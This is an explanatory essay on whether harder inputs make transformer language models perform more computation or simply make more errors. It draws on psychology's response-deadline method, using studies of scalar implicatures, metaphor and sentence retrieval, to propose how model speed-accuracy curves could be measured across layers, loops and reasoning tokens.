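# Whether harder inputs make AI models compute more or only make more errors

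## What it means for an input to cost a model more computation

AI models get some inputs wrong more often than others, and this can happen in two different ways. Suppose a language model answers 95 percent of easy two-choice questions correctly and 70 percent of hard ones. "Is the capital of France Paris or Marseilles?" would be easy, while "Is the capital of Illinois Springfield or Chicago?" would be hard because Chicago is much better known than Springfield. The percentages are invented, but *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) used city pairs like these to compare models with people.

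According to the extra-computation explanation of the gap, harder inputs need more processing before the model can answer correctly. Asked for the capital of Illinois, for example, a model might first arrive at Chicago and need several more steps to reach Springfield. On some questions, it would run out of steps before reaching the correct answer and give whatever answer it had.

According to the more-errors explanation, harder inputs go through the same processing in the same time, but that processing fails more often. The model retrieves the capital of Illinois in as many steps as the capital of France, but the retrieval goes wrong more often, for example because the link between Illinois and Springfield is weak.

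Final accuracy fits both. Let f be the share of questions on which the model finishes its processing before it has to answer, s the share of finished answers that are right, and g the share it gets right by guessing when it has not finished, which is one half with two options. Then

accuracy = f × s + (1 − f) × g

On the easy questions the model always finishes, and s is 0.95. Suppose its accuracy on the hard questions is 70 percent. If it finishes all of them and gets 70 percent right, the more-errors explanation is true. If it finishes only 44 percent but still gets 95 percent of those right, the extra-computation explanation is true (0.44 × 0.95 + 0.56 × 0.5 ≈ 0.70). If it finishes 80 percent and gets 75 percent of those right, each explanation accounts for part of the gap. Testing the model on more questions would measure the 70 percent more precisely but would not show which of these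 cases holds.

Varying the time would help. More steps should raise the model's accuracy on the hard questions towards 95 percent if it is running out of steps, but leave it near 70 percent if it is only making more errors. Psychologists face the same problem with people and address it by forcing answers at set deadlines. To apply their method to a model, we have to decide what counts as time, which requires some knowledge of how these models work.

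### Inside a forward pass

A neural network does a long series of simple calculations on lists of numbers, using multipliers, called weights, learned during training. A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters, according to the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024). The model then turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector.

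These vectors then pass through the network's layers. Each layer takes in a vector for each token and outputs an altered one. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, for instance from "Illinois" to the end of the question, where the answer has to appear. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each token separately. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

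Each layer adds its results to a running internal state, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, one layer does this:

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

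Here h(l) is the state on entry to layer l, a(l) is what attention adds, and m(l) is what the MLP adds after that. Elhage and colleagues point out that because layers only add, whatever an early layer adds stays in the state until a later layer cancels it. The state halfway through the network is therefore a partial answer, and researchers can try to decode a prediction from it. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. A forward pass is one run from the first layer to the last.

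To write more than one token, the model appends each token it chooses to the text and runs a new forward pass on the result. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, called the reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. Users can often choose how much reasoning they want. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists an on/off switch, a token budget and an effort level, none of which changes the model's weights.

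A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step and passes its internal state from each step to the next. Older recurrent networks take one step for each input token. A newer kind, called the recurrent-depth network or looped transformer, runs the same layers over the same tokens several times. *Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage* (2026) defines the depth of a standard model as the number of different layers it uses in sequence for each token.

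### The same arithmetic for easy and hard inputs

The extra-computation explanation at first seems impossible for a standard transformer, because every token goes through every layer once. The network can't run layer 40 twice for the hard question about Illinois or stop at layer 12 for the easy one about France. Most large language models spend a fixed amount of computation on every token, as Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, and *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) likewise notes that "easy" and "hard" tokens get the same number of layers. If the two questions contain the same number of tokens, the model does the same number of multiplications and additions for both.

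The proviso about length matters because hard questions are often long. Attention compares tokens with one another, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length (*Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, 2025). *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses short family stories from which a model has to infer how two people are related. An easy story gives two relations to combine (Michael has a son John, John has a sister Elizabeth) and a harder one gives five. The model uses the same number of layers for both, and the harder story takes more arithmetic only because it has more words. The easy story would take just as much if it were padded to the same length with irrelevant sentences.

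A few designs loosen the rule. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of many alternative sublayers, so different inputs use different weights, though the total computation stays about the same as in an ordinary transformer. *Mixture-of-Depths* (2024) describes a design that lets some tokens skip a layer. In this design, engineers still decide in advance how many tokens each layer will process, and that number sets the total computation.

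The order of the arithmetic matters more than the amount. A transformer does a great deal of work in parallel within each layer but little serial work, meaning steps that must wait for the result of an earlier step. Csordás and colleagues attribute this to the lack of recurrence across layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states that in a network with L layers, information travels at most L steps in one forward pass.

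So a question can require more facts without requiring more steps. Suppose an answer depends on seven separate facts, and the model retrieves each one correctly 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. It will get all seven right about 70 percent of the time (0.95 to the seventh power). If it retrieves them side by side, in the same layers, the question takes no more steps than a question about one fact, but the model is more likely to make an error. If the facts form a chain, so that the model needs each one to look up the next, the question also takes more steps.

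Theorists have proved that the shortage of serial steps puts some problems out of reach of a single forward pass, but the proofs seldom settle a particular case. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) restates a theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu, by which a transformer with L layers fails to compose L functions in sequence whenever

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where H is the number of attention heads (units of attention that work in parallel) in each layer, d the size of each head, p the number of bits per number, and n the size of the problem. Put in 32 heads of size 128 at 16 bits, and the left side comes to 65,536. Even for a network with one layer, the theorem then applies only when n is at least 2 to the power of 256, which is larger than any input anyone could ever store. There is a ceiling, then. Whether the question about Illinois comes anywhere near it is something that only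 experiments can show.

### Three senses of "more computation"

Even if the arithmetic is the same, one input could require more computation than another in three senses, which are easy to confuse.

The simplest meaning is that the model executes more steps. A standard transformer cannot do this within a forward pass, but a recurrent-depth network can repeat its loop more times. *LT2* (2026) explains that in the basic version every token gets the same number of loops. With a halting mechanism, the number can vary between tokens and between inputs. A reasoning model can also execute more steps by writing a longer trace. Writing T tokens takes T sequential forward passes, and the written tokens carry information from each pass to the later ones. Loops and tokens are easy to count, but it is much harder to tell whether the input required them, since a model with a poor halting rule or a habit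 of wordiness may run forty steps on a question it could have answered after ten.

A model may also execute the same steps for every input, but the answer may become available later for some. Say an experimenter can decode Paris from the state after layer 20, but can't decode Springfield until layer 28. All the layers run in both cases. Hu and colleagues describe this as different "amounts" of computation in a network with a fixed number of layers. The quotation marks are apt because the network does the same total work on both questions, and only the share done before the answer becomes available differs. This difference saves computation only if someone builds the network so that it can stop early. That is difficult because the layer at which a prediction settled is known only after all the layers have run, so a practical system would need some signal during the run that further layers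 will change nothing. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) raises this difficulty about models that make predictions from tables of data.

An input may also require more computation in the sense that more of the executed steps are causally needed. A layer is causally needed for an answer if removing it, or altering what it writes, changes that answer. Csordás and colleagues give a reason to expect harder inputs to need more layers. A network that solves a problem in parts has to solve the parts before combining them, and since a layer can only use what earlier layers have produced, the combining must happen in a later layer. A family story with five relations should then depend on more layers than a story with two. For example, removing layer 25 might ruin the answer to the long story but not the short one.

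Curth and colleagues describe a model as showing "adaptive depth use" when the effective depth it relies on grows with task difficulty. This could mean that the answer becomes available at a later layer or that it causally depends on more layers. They are right to measure the two separately, because a result for one sense of "more computation" does not settle the others. The answers to two questions might depend on the same number of layers, but the harder question's answer would appear later if its layers were higher in the network. Or both answers might appear at layer 20, with one depending on all 20 layers and the other on only five. A recurrent-depth network might also run ten more loops on a hard input after its answer had settled, executing more computation even though the answer did not need it.

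Decoding Springfield at layer 20 shows that the information is available there, but not whether later layers use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) distinguishes the information that is present from the information the model uses. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to intervene in the network and see whether the answer changes, a point that *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) also stresses.

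A standard transformer runs the same number of layers in every forward pass, so for a single pass, the extra-computation explanation has to mean that correct answers to harder inputs emerge at later layers or depend on more layers. On this view, the model must give an answer at the last layer even if its computation is unfinished, which tends to happen with hard inputs. Under the more-errors explanation, correct answers to hard inputs emerge at the same layers as correct answers to easy ones and depend on the same layers, but the model answers fewer hard inputs correctly.

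### What depends on the answer

The remedy for errors depends on their cause. More loops, a longer trace or a deeper network should help a model that runs out of steps. But a model that retrieves the wrong information from the right place needs better training, and extra steps may only lead it to the same mistake.

The question matters to people who try to interpret models because layers that contribute little on average may be dispensable, or they may be what Curth and colleagues call reserve capacity, which is used only on hard inputs. If they are reserve capacity, tests on easy inputs would not reveal the harm of removing them. The limit on serial steps also matters for oversight, because a problem that needs more steps in sequence than one forward pass provides forces a model to put intermediate results into its written trace, where people can at least read them. *Quantifying the Necessity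 of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) argues on these grounds that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within a single pass. How much reasoning a model can do without writing it down therefore depends partly on how much more it can use its existing layers when inputs are hard.

Hu and colleagues add that if researchers could measure the load an input places on a model, they could design tests that show whether a model fails because it lacks the ability being tested or because of the task's incidental demands.

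The same paper treats models as a way to study people. Most comparisons between the two look only at outputs, checking whether a model gives high probability to what people find likely. But a model and a person might both have trouble naming Springfield as the capital of Illinois for different reasons, one because the answer takes longer to reach and the other because the memory is weak, and their scores would look alike. To claim that a model resembles people in how it processes a question, a researcher needs a measure in the model that corresponds to the time a person takes. People's response times are easy to record but harder to interpret. Someone who takes longer to name the capital of Illinois than the capital of France may need the extra time to reach the answer, or may only be more careful with a question that looks like a trick.

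## How response deadlines separate speed from accuracy in people

People take longer over hard questions partly because they choose to. In an ordinary experiment, participants decide when to answer. Davidson and Martin (2013), in *Modeling accuracy as a function of response time*, point out that the standard participants use to decide this is unknown and probably shifts during the experiment. The longer participants wait, the more often they are right. Psychologists call this a speed-accuracy trade-off, and Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, describes it in insects and rodents as well as primates.

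Suppose people take 600 milliseconds (ms) to name the capital of France and 900 ms to name the capital of Illinois. We cannot tell from their accuracy whether the extra 300 ms was spent on retrieval or on caution. Foraker, Cunnings and Martin (2023), in *Speed-Accuracy Tradeoff Modeling and its Interface with Experimental Syntax*, explain that checking accuracy works only if the accuracy and the time come from the same moment. We would need to know how accurate people were about Illinois at 600 ms, but they had not yet answered by then.

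To separate speed from accuracy, experimenters decide when people answer instead of letting them choose. They make people answer at a set moment, vary that moment from trial to trial, and plot accuracy against time.

### From a tone to a curve

In studies of language, participants usually read a sentence whose last word determines whether it is true or acceptable. The experimenter chooses the lag between the appearance of that word and a tone. When the tone sounds, the participant must immediately press one of two keys, even if unsure. The lags range from almost nothing, when people can only guess, to several seconds, when more time would no longer help. Answers count only if they come within a short window after the tone, usually 300 ms at most, according to *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer*. Researchers typically discard the rest. The time on the horizontal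 axis is the lag plus the average delay between the tone and the key press.

Strictly speaking, a tone like this is a response signal. Dambacher and Hubner, in *Investigating the speed-accuracy trade-off*, reserve "deadline" for a limit participants know in advance and must beat, whereas signals often come at unpredictable moments. Many researchers use "response deadline" for both. Unpredictable signals are useful because someone who knew they had only 100 ms might read the question differently from the start.

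Some experimenters sound one tone per trial and others sound several. In *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction*, participants answered at each of 18 tones spaced 250 ms apart. Using several tones yields many more answers per sentence, but a person who has just pressed "true" will probably press it again at the next tone, so the extra answers add less information than the same number of independent answers would.

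At each lag, researchers convert the answers into d′ (d-prime), a measure of accuracy that corrects for a preference for one key. Without the correction, a participant who pressed "true" every time would get every true sentence right without reading any of them. The formula is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A hit is answering "true" to a true sentence, and a false alarm is answering "true" to a false one. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 98 percent about 2. A participant who says "true" to 84 percent of the true sentences and 16 percent of the false ones has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. Another participant, who is readier to say "true" and does so for 98 percent of the true sentences and 50 percent of the false ones, has a d′ of 2 − 0 = 2. The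 first gets 84 percent correct and the second 74 percent, but they are equally good at telling true sentences from false ones. A d′ of 0 is chance, and a d′ near 4 is almost perfect.

Researchers then fit a curve to the d′ values:

d′(t) = λ(1 − exp(−β(t − δ))) for t > δ, otherwise 0

People guess until time δ, the intercept. Accuracy then climbs steeply before flattening out at λ, the asymptote. The rate β determines how quickly accuracy approaches λ. In the first 1/β seconds after δ, accuracy covers 63 percent of the distance from chance to λ, whatever the value of λ. The curve therefore separates speed from accuracy, because accuracy on two kinds of question can level off at very different values but approach them equally fast.

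Foraker and colleagues relate the parameters to the times at which a mental process finishes. λ is lower if the process fails more often or delivers poorer information. The intercept δ reflects the fastest trials, so it moves later when every trial needs an extra operation. The rate β reflects the spread of finishing times, and it falls when some trials take much longer than others, for example because readers misunderstand a sentence and have to start again. A difference in λ alone therefore favours the more-errors explanation, while a difference in δ or β favours the extra-computation explanation.

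The earlier formula for accuracy, f × s + (1 − f) × g, can also describe the effect of a deadline, which changes f, the share of trials on which processing has finished. If finishing times follow an exponential distribution that starts at δ, then f equals 1 − exp(−β(t − δ)), and λ corresponds to s, the success rate of finished trials. This correspondence is loose because d′ is not a percentage.

The curve also shows how badly ordinary response times can mislead about processing speed. Suppose easy and hard questions have the same intercept (0.3 seconds) and the same rate (3 per second), but the easy ones have an asymptote of 3 and the hard ones an asymptote of 2. A person who answers whenever their d′ would reach 1.9 will answer the easy questions after 0.63 seconds and the hard ones after 1.3 seconds. The hard questions take twice as long even though the person processes both kinds at the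 same rate.

### "Some elephants are mammals"

*Distinguishing speed from accuracy in scalar implicatures* (Bott, Bailey and Grodner, 2012) applied the method to sentences that are true on one reading and false on another. Logically, "some elephants are mammals" means that at least some are, which is true. In conversation, "some" tends to suggest "not all", an inference that linguists call a scalar implicature. The sentence is false on this pragmatic reading because all elephants are mammals.

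According to one theory, listeners automatically add "not all" to "some" and must cancel it to reach the logical reading, so the logical reading should take longer. In 2004, Bott and Noveck found instead that participants took longer over the pragmatic reading, "some but not all". But those participants chose when to answer, and they may have taken longer because it is harder to check that no elephant falls outside the mammals than to find one that falls inside.

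In their first experiment, Bott and colleagues tested 30 students and dropped one who missed the response window on more than half the trials. They used instructions and feedback to train 14 of the remaining 29 to give the logical answer and 15 to give the pragmatic one. After 420 practice trials with the tone, participants read the test sentences one word at a time, and the tone sounded 27, 100, 200, 300, 400, 600, 800 or 2,500 ms after the last word appeared. Each participant judged 240 sentences like "some elephants are mammals", 30 at each lag. Other sentences kept them from guessing the answer early. For example, "some elephants are Indian" is true on both readings, so the pragmatic group could not learn to reject every sentence beginning "some elephants are".

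A hit was the answer "true" for the logical group and "false" for the pragmatic group. False alarms were the logical group's "true" answers to sentences like "all elephants are insects" and the pragmatic group's "false" answers to sentences like "all elephants are mammals". The researchers added 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, because z is infinite at 0 and 100 percent.

The table gives the values they fitted to each group's combined data, and the d′ that follows from them at three moments.

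| | Logical reading | Pragmatic reading |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptote λ | 3.29 | 2.68 |
| Rate β (per second) | 3.73 | 1.66 |
| Intercept δ (seconds) | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| d′ at 0.5 s | 1.61 (49% of λ) | 0.45 (17% of λ) |
| d′ at 1 s | 3.03 (92% of λ) | 1.71 (64% of λ) |
| d′ at 3 s | 3.29 (100% of λ) | 2.64 (99% of λ) |

At three seconds, slightly beyond the last lag, both groups have practically reached their asymptotes, so the remaining gap is in accuracy. At half a second, most of the gap is due to speed. If the pragmatic group had differed only in its asymptote, its d′ at half a second would have been 1.31, or 49 percent of its asymptote of 2.68, instead of the actual 0.45.

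To test whether the difference in speed could be chance, Bott and colleagues compared models of increasing complexity. The simplest gave each group its own asymptote but a shared rate and intercept. The fullest gave each group its own value for all three. A model with more parameters always fits at least as well, but the fullest model improved the fit by more than chance would produce (χ² = 22.35 with 2 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). Adding only separate rates or only separate intercepts also improved on the simplest model, with χ² values of 19.81 and 14.76.

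Those last two improvements overlap considerably. If the statistics are additive, as likelihood-ratio statistics are, then adding separate intercepts to a model that already has separate rates improves it by only 22.35 − 19.81 = 2.54, which chance would produce about one time in nine. Adding separate rates to a model that already has separate intercepts improves it by 7.59, which is hard to attribute to chance. The combined data therefore show that the groups differed in speed, and suggest that the difference was in the rate.

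Fits to individual participants suggest that the groups differed in intercept instead. The intercept was 0.33 seconds in the logical group and 0.47 in the pragmatic group (p = 0.006), while the difference in rate was not significant (p = 0.085). The researchers repeated the analysis with the same false-alarm measure for both groups, in case the groups' different control sentences had created the effect. The intercepts still differed clearly, but the individual rates did not (p = 0.65).

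Averaging may explain part of this disagreement. If some members of a group rise above chance at 0.3 seconds and others at 0.6, the group's average rises above chance at 0.3 seconds and then climbs slowly, so late starts by some individuals look like a slow rate in the group. But whichever parameter differed, the pragmatic reading was slower, and participants could not hold back their responses. This is strong evidence against the theory that people get the pragmatic reading automatically and have to cancel it to reach the logical one. The result also shows that both explanations can be true of the same sentences, since the pragmatic group was slower and also ended up less accurate. However, Bott and colleagues did not report a test of the asymptotes from this experiment's fitted curves.

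### Errors that rise before they fall

The same experiment offers a different kind of evidence for an additional stage. Suppose people first reach the wrong reading and then replace it. Early in processing they should make more and more errors, as the wrong reading becomes available, and the errors should decline only once the right reading takes over. To look for this pattern, Bott and colleagues calculated a pseudo-d′:

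pseudo-d′ = z(error rate on the critical sentences) − z(error rate on control sentences)

Among the logical participants, the measure started well below zero, because people were inclined to press "true", and then climbed steadily towards zero. Among the pragmatic participants, it rose to a peak at about 700 ms and then fell back. The rise between the first and fifth lags was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Bott and colleagues conclude that people in the pragmatic group seem to have reached the logical reading before the pragmatic one, the reverse of what the automatic theory predicts.

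The peak is weaker evidence for two stages than it looks, because pseudo-d′ compares critical sentences with control sentences and so also rises if people become accurate on the controls sooner. If the error rate starts at 50 percent for both kinds of sentence, then falls to 10 percent on the controls while staying at 50 on the critical sentences, pseudo-d′ rises from 0 to about 1.3. It returns to 0 once errors on the critical sentences also fall to 10 percent. In this invented case, a single slow stage produces the entire peak, and nobody ever holds the wrong reading. An error rate that rose above its starting level would be much harder to explain without a change of mind, provided that people's preference for one response key stayed the same.

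### When only the asymptote differs

Metaphors give a cleaner case for the more-errors explanation. McElree and Nordlie (1999), in *Literal and figurative interpretations are computed in equal time*, asked people to judge under response signals whether strings of words were meaningful. They found no difference in speed between literal and figurative strings, but accuracy levelled off at a lower level for the figurative ones. People failed to find a sensible interpretation of a metaphor more often, but when they found one, it came as quickly as a literal one. This is evidence against an older view that people who read "those dancers are butterflies" first work out the literal meaning, reject it, and then construct another, which should take extra time. In an ordinary experiment, people could have made up for the difficulty by waiting, which would have produced the longer response times that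 seemed to support that view.

Bambini, Bott and Schumacher (2021), in *It is not always a matter of time*, found the same pattern in Italian. They analysed 17 participants, who answered several times per sentence. Metaphors had a lower asymptote than literal sentences, by a median of about 1.6 in d′, which is a very large difference, but neither the rate nor the intercept differed significantly. The researchers also tested metonymies, such as "that student reads Camilleri", where the novelist's name stands for his books. Metonymies had a slightly lower asymptote than literal sentences. They also had a later intercept when the researchers analysed the data by participant, but not when they analysed it by sentence, perhaps because each sentence had too few answers for a reliable curve. An earlier study of metonymy by Bott, Rees and Frisson had found no difference in speed.

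Brian McElree used response deadlines to study how people find an earlier word when a later one requires it. In "this was the book that the editor admired", the reader has to connect "admired" with "book". McElree (2000) moved the two words apart by inserting one or two clauses, as in "the book that the editor who the receptionist married admired". Participants judged such sentences, along with unacceptable versions ending in "amused", at six moments between 50 and 3,000 ms after the last word. Foraker and colleagues report that the asymptote fell as the distance grew, while the rate and the intercept stayed the same. If readers had searched backwards through the sentence, the intercept should have come later with each added clause. McElree concluded that readers go straight to the stored word, using its content as a cue, and that other words make them more likely to retrieve the wrong one.

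On McElree's account, the longer sentences need the same retrieval as the shorter ones, not more steps, and people get worse at them because that retrieval fails more often.

Speed did change in one comparison. Processing was exceptionally fast when McElree and colleagues (2003) put the subject directly before its verb, as in "the book ripped". They proposed that readers don't need to retrieve the last item they read because it is still in the focus of attention. Once other words separated the subject from the verb, adding more did not systematically reduce speed.

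Critics have objected that participants in these experiments see every version of every sentence and may develop habits that ordinary readers don't have. Foraker and colleagues reply that other measures, including eye-tracking during normal reading, have led to similar conclusions.

### How much a missing difference in speed is worth

The more serious objection is that the case for the more-errors explanation depends on finding no difference in speed, and an experiment can miss a real difference because it is too small. An experiment's chance of detecting a real difference is called its power.

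Logačev and Bozkurt (2021), in *Statistical Power in Response Signal Paradigm Experiments*, used simulation to estimate the statistical power of these experiments. They generated artificial participants with known curves and answers at 17 lags, drew experiments of 10 to 50 participants from them, and counted how often standard analyses detected the built-in difference. The analyses detected differences in asymptote of more than 0.6 in d′ over 80 percent of the time, except in the very smallest experiments. For many sample sizes, they detected differences in intercept less than half the time, and they detected differences in rate even less often. Experiments with several answers per trial performed worst, usually with less than a 25 percent chance of detecting a difference in rate even when 1/β differed by 150 ms. Psychologists expect differences of about 50 to 100 ms in language research.

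Logačev and Bozkurt acknowledge that these exact figures depend on how they modelled the link between successive answers in a trial. Pankratz, Yadav and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical properties of the speed-accuracy trade-off (SAT) paradigm in sentence processing*, also found too little power, in an analysis based on data from the study with 18 tones per trial. Power is low partly because researchers have usually fitted each person's curve separately and then compared the estimates. Pankratz and colleagues instead fitted a hierarchical model, which estimates everyone's curve together and so uses the other participants' data to inform the estimate for someone with noisy data. Logačev and Bozkurt hope that such models will increase power.

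The imbalance between the parameters favours the explanation that harder sentences only cause more errors. If harder sentences lower the asymptote and also slow people down by 70 ms, a typical experiment will probably detect the lower asymptote but miss the slowing. The Italian study of metaphor, with 17 participants and several answers per trial, is especially vulnerable to this bias.

McElree's experiments did detect a difference in speed when subject and verb were adjacent, so the method can pick up such differences. His results make a large slowdown for each added clause unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one. The 2012 experiment on "some" found a difference in speed, which low power cannot explain, though small experiments that find an effect tend to exaggerate its size.

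### Rate and intercept can stand in for each other

A related difficulty appeared in the elephant data, where the group fit favoured the rate and the individual fits favoured the intercept. A curve that starts late and climbs steeply can pass through almost the same points as one that starts early and climbs gently. For example, two curves with an asymptote of 3, one with δ = 0.40 and β = 2.0 and the other with δ = 0.45 and β = 2.2, always differ by less than 0.3 in d′. With 30 sentences of each kind at a lag, chance alone typically moves a participant's d′ by 0.3 or more, so one person's answers are not enough to distinguish the two curves reliably.

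Estimates of the asymptote can also be confused with estimates of speed. If the last lags come before accuracy has levelled off, the fitted curve may have too low an asymptote when accuracy is in fact still rising slowly. Foraker and colleagues recommend allowing different asymptotes only if the observed d′ values at long lags reliably differ. Researchers can then fix the asymptote, λ, at the average of the last two or three d′ values, so that a difference in speed cannot change it, and let only one of the two speed parameters vary at a time. Foraker and colleagues also recommend accepting a difference only if it appears consistently across individuals.

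The two speed parameters can also be combined into the sum δ + 1/β, the time by which accuracy has reached 63 percent of its asymptote. For the elephant sentences, the sum is about 590 ms on the logical reading and 990 ms on the pragmatic one. It is a more robust summary, but in simulations by Logačev and Bozkurt, differences in the sum were no easier to detect than differences in the intercept alone.

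### Evidence that builds up gradually

Diffusion models describe a decision as a gradual accumulation of noisy evidence, whereas the argument so far has treated a mental process as something that either finishes or doesn't. As a person decides between two answers, a running total of the evidence drifts up or down until it hits one of two boundaries, which triggers the answer. The drift rate, the average speed at which the total moves in the right direction, represents the quality of the evidence. The distance between the boundaries represents how much evidence the person demands. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, hold that a harder stimulus lowers the quality of the evidence, while instructions to hurry lower the amount required.

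Poorer evidence therefore causes both longer response times and more errors. The accumulated evidence takes longer to reach a boundary and reaches the wrong one more often, without any added or repeated operations.

What would happen at a deadline? In the simplest version, with the boundaries left out, let the drift rate average v for true sentences and −v for false ones, and vary between trials with standard deviation η. Let the moment-to-moment noise have standard deviation s. After t seconds,

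d′(t) = 2vt / √(s²t + η²t²)

The curve levels off at 2v/η. If a harder sentence has half the drift rate, d′ halves at every moment, so the asymptote drops but the curve approaches it at the same relative speed. A researcher who fitted the exponential curve would conclude that only accuracy differed, which is right in the sense that the evidence is poorer and the process is unchanged. The two accounts still differ on what a deadline interrupts. On this account, the total is only partly accumulated on every trial when an early tone sounds, whereas on the other, some trials have finished and others have not.

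The two accounts can be combined. According to Ohio State University's *Annotated diffusion model papers list*, Roger Ratcliff introduced implicit boundaries for response signals in 1988, so that on some trials the accumulated evidence reaches a boundary before the tone sounds. In *Modeling response signal and response time data*, Ratcliff (2006) tested the diffusion model and a rival model from the same family on people who had done both kinds of experiment. This is a stricter test than fitting a curve to either set of data alone.

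According to another entry in the list, the diffusion model passes a test for serial inserted processes. The model contains a single continuous process, yet it produced the pattern of response times that psychologists had taken as a sign of an additional step. This makes extra stages harder to infer from that pattern.

The diffusion model also fails to explain some effects of time pressure. In *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, Rafiei and Rahnev (2021) had 20 people judge the tilt of striped patches 5,000 times each, at five levels of contrast and five levels of time pressure. Contrast should have changed only the drift rate, and time pressure only the boundaries. A model built on this assumption failed to reproduce three features of the response times, including that errors were faster than correct answers under high pressure but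 slower as the pressure eased. When the researchers let every parameter vary, both contrast and time pressure changed all of them, and the fit was still imperfect. The study created time pressure with penalties for slow answers rather than with tones, so it doesn't show how well the model fits deadline curves. But it does mean we can't assume that difficulty and caution affect separate parameters of the diffusion model.

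### A slower stage or an added one

Even a well-established delay can have more than one possible cause. The pragmatic reading's intercept was 70 ms later in the combined data, which could mean that this reading requires an additional 70 ms stage or that a stage both readings share takes 70 ms longer for it. Both possibilities involve extra processing rather than more frequent failure, so this uncertainty doesn't support the more-errors explanation. It does limit what anyone can conclude about how the mind performs the task.

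A slower rate doesn't rule out an added stage either. Bott and colleagues note that an additional process can show up in the rate or the intercept, depending on how much its duration varies. A stage that always takes 70 ms shifts the whole curve to the right, while one that takes anywhere from 10 to 300 ms moves the start very little and mainly makes accuracy rise more slowly.

The pragmatic reading of "some" as "some but not all" contains a negation, which might be slow to process however people arrive at it. In a further experiment, Bott and colleagues therefore compared "some", read this way, with "only some", which states the same restriction explicitly. They concluded that the inference itself takes time beyond what the more complicated meaning requires.

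The strongest evidence for added steps would come from varying their number. If people search a list one item at a time, at a roughly constant rate, each item they have to pass should delay the intercept by the same amount. McElree's sentences with no, one and two inserted clauses allowed this test, and the intercepts did not move. The elephant sentences have only two readings, so their single difference of 70 ms cannot show whether the delay would grow in equal steps.

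## Measuring accuracy and time in a model

In a deadline experiment, a person presses a key just after a tone, and the experimenter records the answer and the time. A model has no such signal and normally gives one answer, when it finishes computing. To draw a model's speed-accuracy curve, a researcher has to choose a unit of time, find a way to get an answer after a given number of units, and decide how to score it.

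### What can stand for time

| Measure | One unit | How to impose a deadline | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | One attention part and one MLP | Decode an answer from the state after, say, layer 12 | The format of the state, which the model's output stage may be unable to read until the last layers |
| Arithmetic operations (FLOPs) | One addition or multiplication | Fix a budget and stop when the model has spent it | Long inputs use up the budget sooner, and parallel work costs as much as serial work |
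| Repeated steps | One run through the shared layers of a recurrent-depth network | Stop the loop after a set number of runs | The network may never have had to answer after so few runs, or so many, in training |
| Written tokens | One token of the reasoning trace, which takes one forward pass | Cut the trace after, say, 200 tokens and ask for an answer | The text the model reads, which now contains a broken-off argument and a request to answer |
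| Wall-clock seconds | One second on a particular machine | Cut the model off after a set time | Speed, which depends on the hardware, the software and the other requests the machine is handling |

Layers are the natural unit of time within a single forward pass, because each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. Layers can also be divided into smaller steps. *Transformer Dynamics* counts two steps per layer, since attention and the MLP each update the residual stream, so Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers, has 64 "pseudo-time steps".

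Layers are not equal units of time, as milliseconds are. Each layer has its own weights and may do a different job, so layers 3 and 30 may not make equal progress. Comparing layers across models is even harder because models differ in depth. The language models that Hu and colleagues tested have between 12 and 126 layers, so layer 12 is the end of one model and less than a tenth of the way through another. Dividing each layer's number by the model's total number of layers puts both models on a scale from 0 to 1, but this assumes that one layer of the small model corresponds to about ten of the large one.

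The amount of arithmetic a model does is a good measure of total computation but a poor measure of time, because padding a question adds arithmetic without adding serial steps. A written token is a very large unit of time because the model runs all its layers to produce each one. A 32-layer model that writes 100 tokens runs 3,200 layers in sequence.

### Deadlines and stopping times

Accuracy at layer 12 is a deadline measure, because the experimenter picks the layer and uses it for every question. The settling layer, after which the decoded answer no longer changes, and the length of a reasoning trace are both stopping times. They vary between questions, as people's response times do when they choose when to answer. A longer stopping time may not mean that the question needed more computation, which is the problem psychologists use deadlines to avoid. For example, a model that writes 300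 tokens about the capital of France and 900 about the capital of Illinois may have needed the extra 600, or it may have kept checking an answer it had already reached.

Measuring a model's settling layer, the layer after which its answer stops changing, involves no trade-off between speed and accuracy, because the model runs all its layers anyway and the experimenter finds the settling layer afterwards. The trade-off appears when engineers let a network stop early. *SimLens* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every few layers how widely the model's probabilities are spread over different answers, and stops once the spread falls below a threshold. A higher threshold makes the system faster but less accurate, much as people become when told to hurry.

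A forward pass can supply both kinds of measure at once. Experimenters can decode an answer after every layer without disturbing the layers that follow, whereas a person who has answered at one tone is likely to repeat the answer at the next. The two measures are related:

accuracy at layer l = share settled on the right answer by layer l + share right at layer l but due to change

Suppose that after layer 12 a model has settled on the right answer to 50 of 100 questions. Its decoded answers to another 10 are also right at that layer but will change before the final layer. Accuracy at layer 12 is then 60 percent, although the model has settled on the right answer to only 50 percent of the questions.

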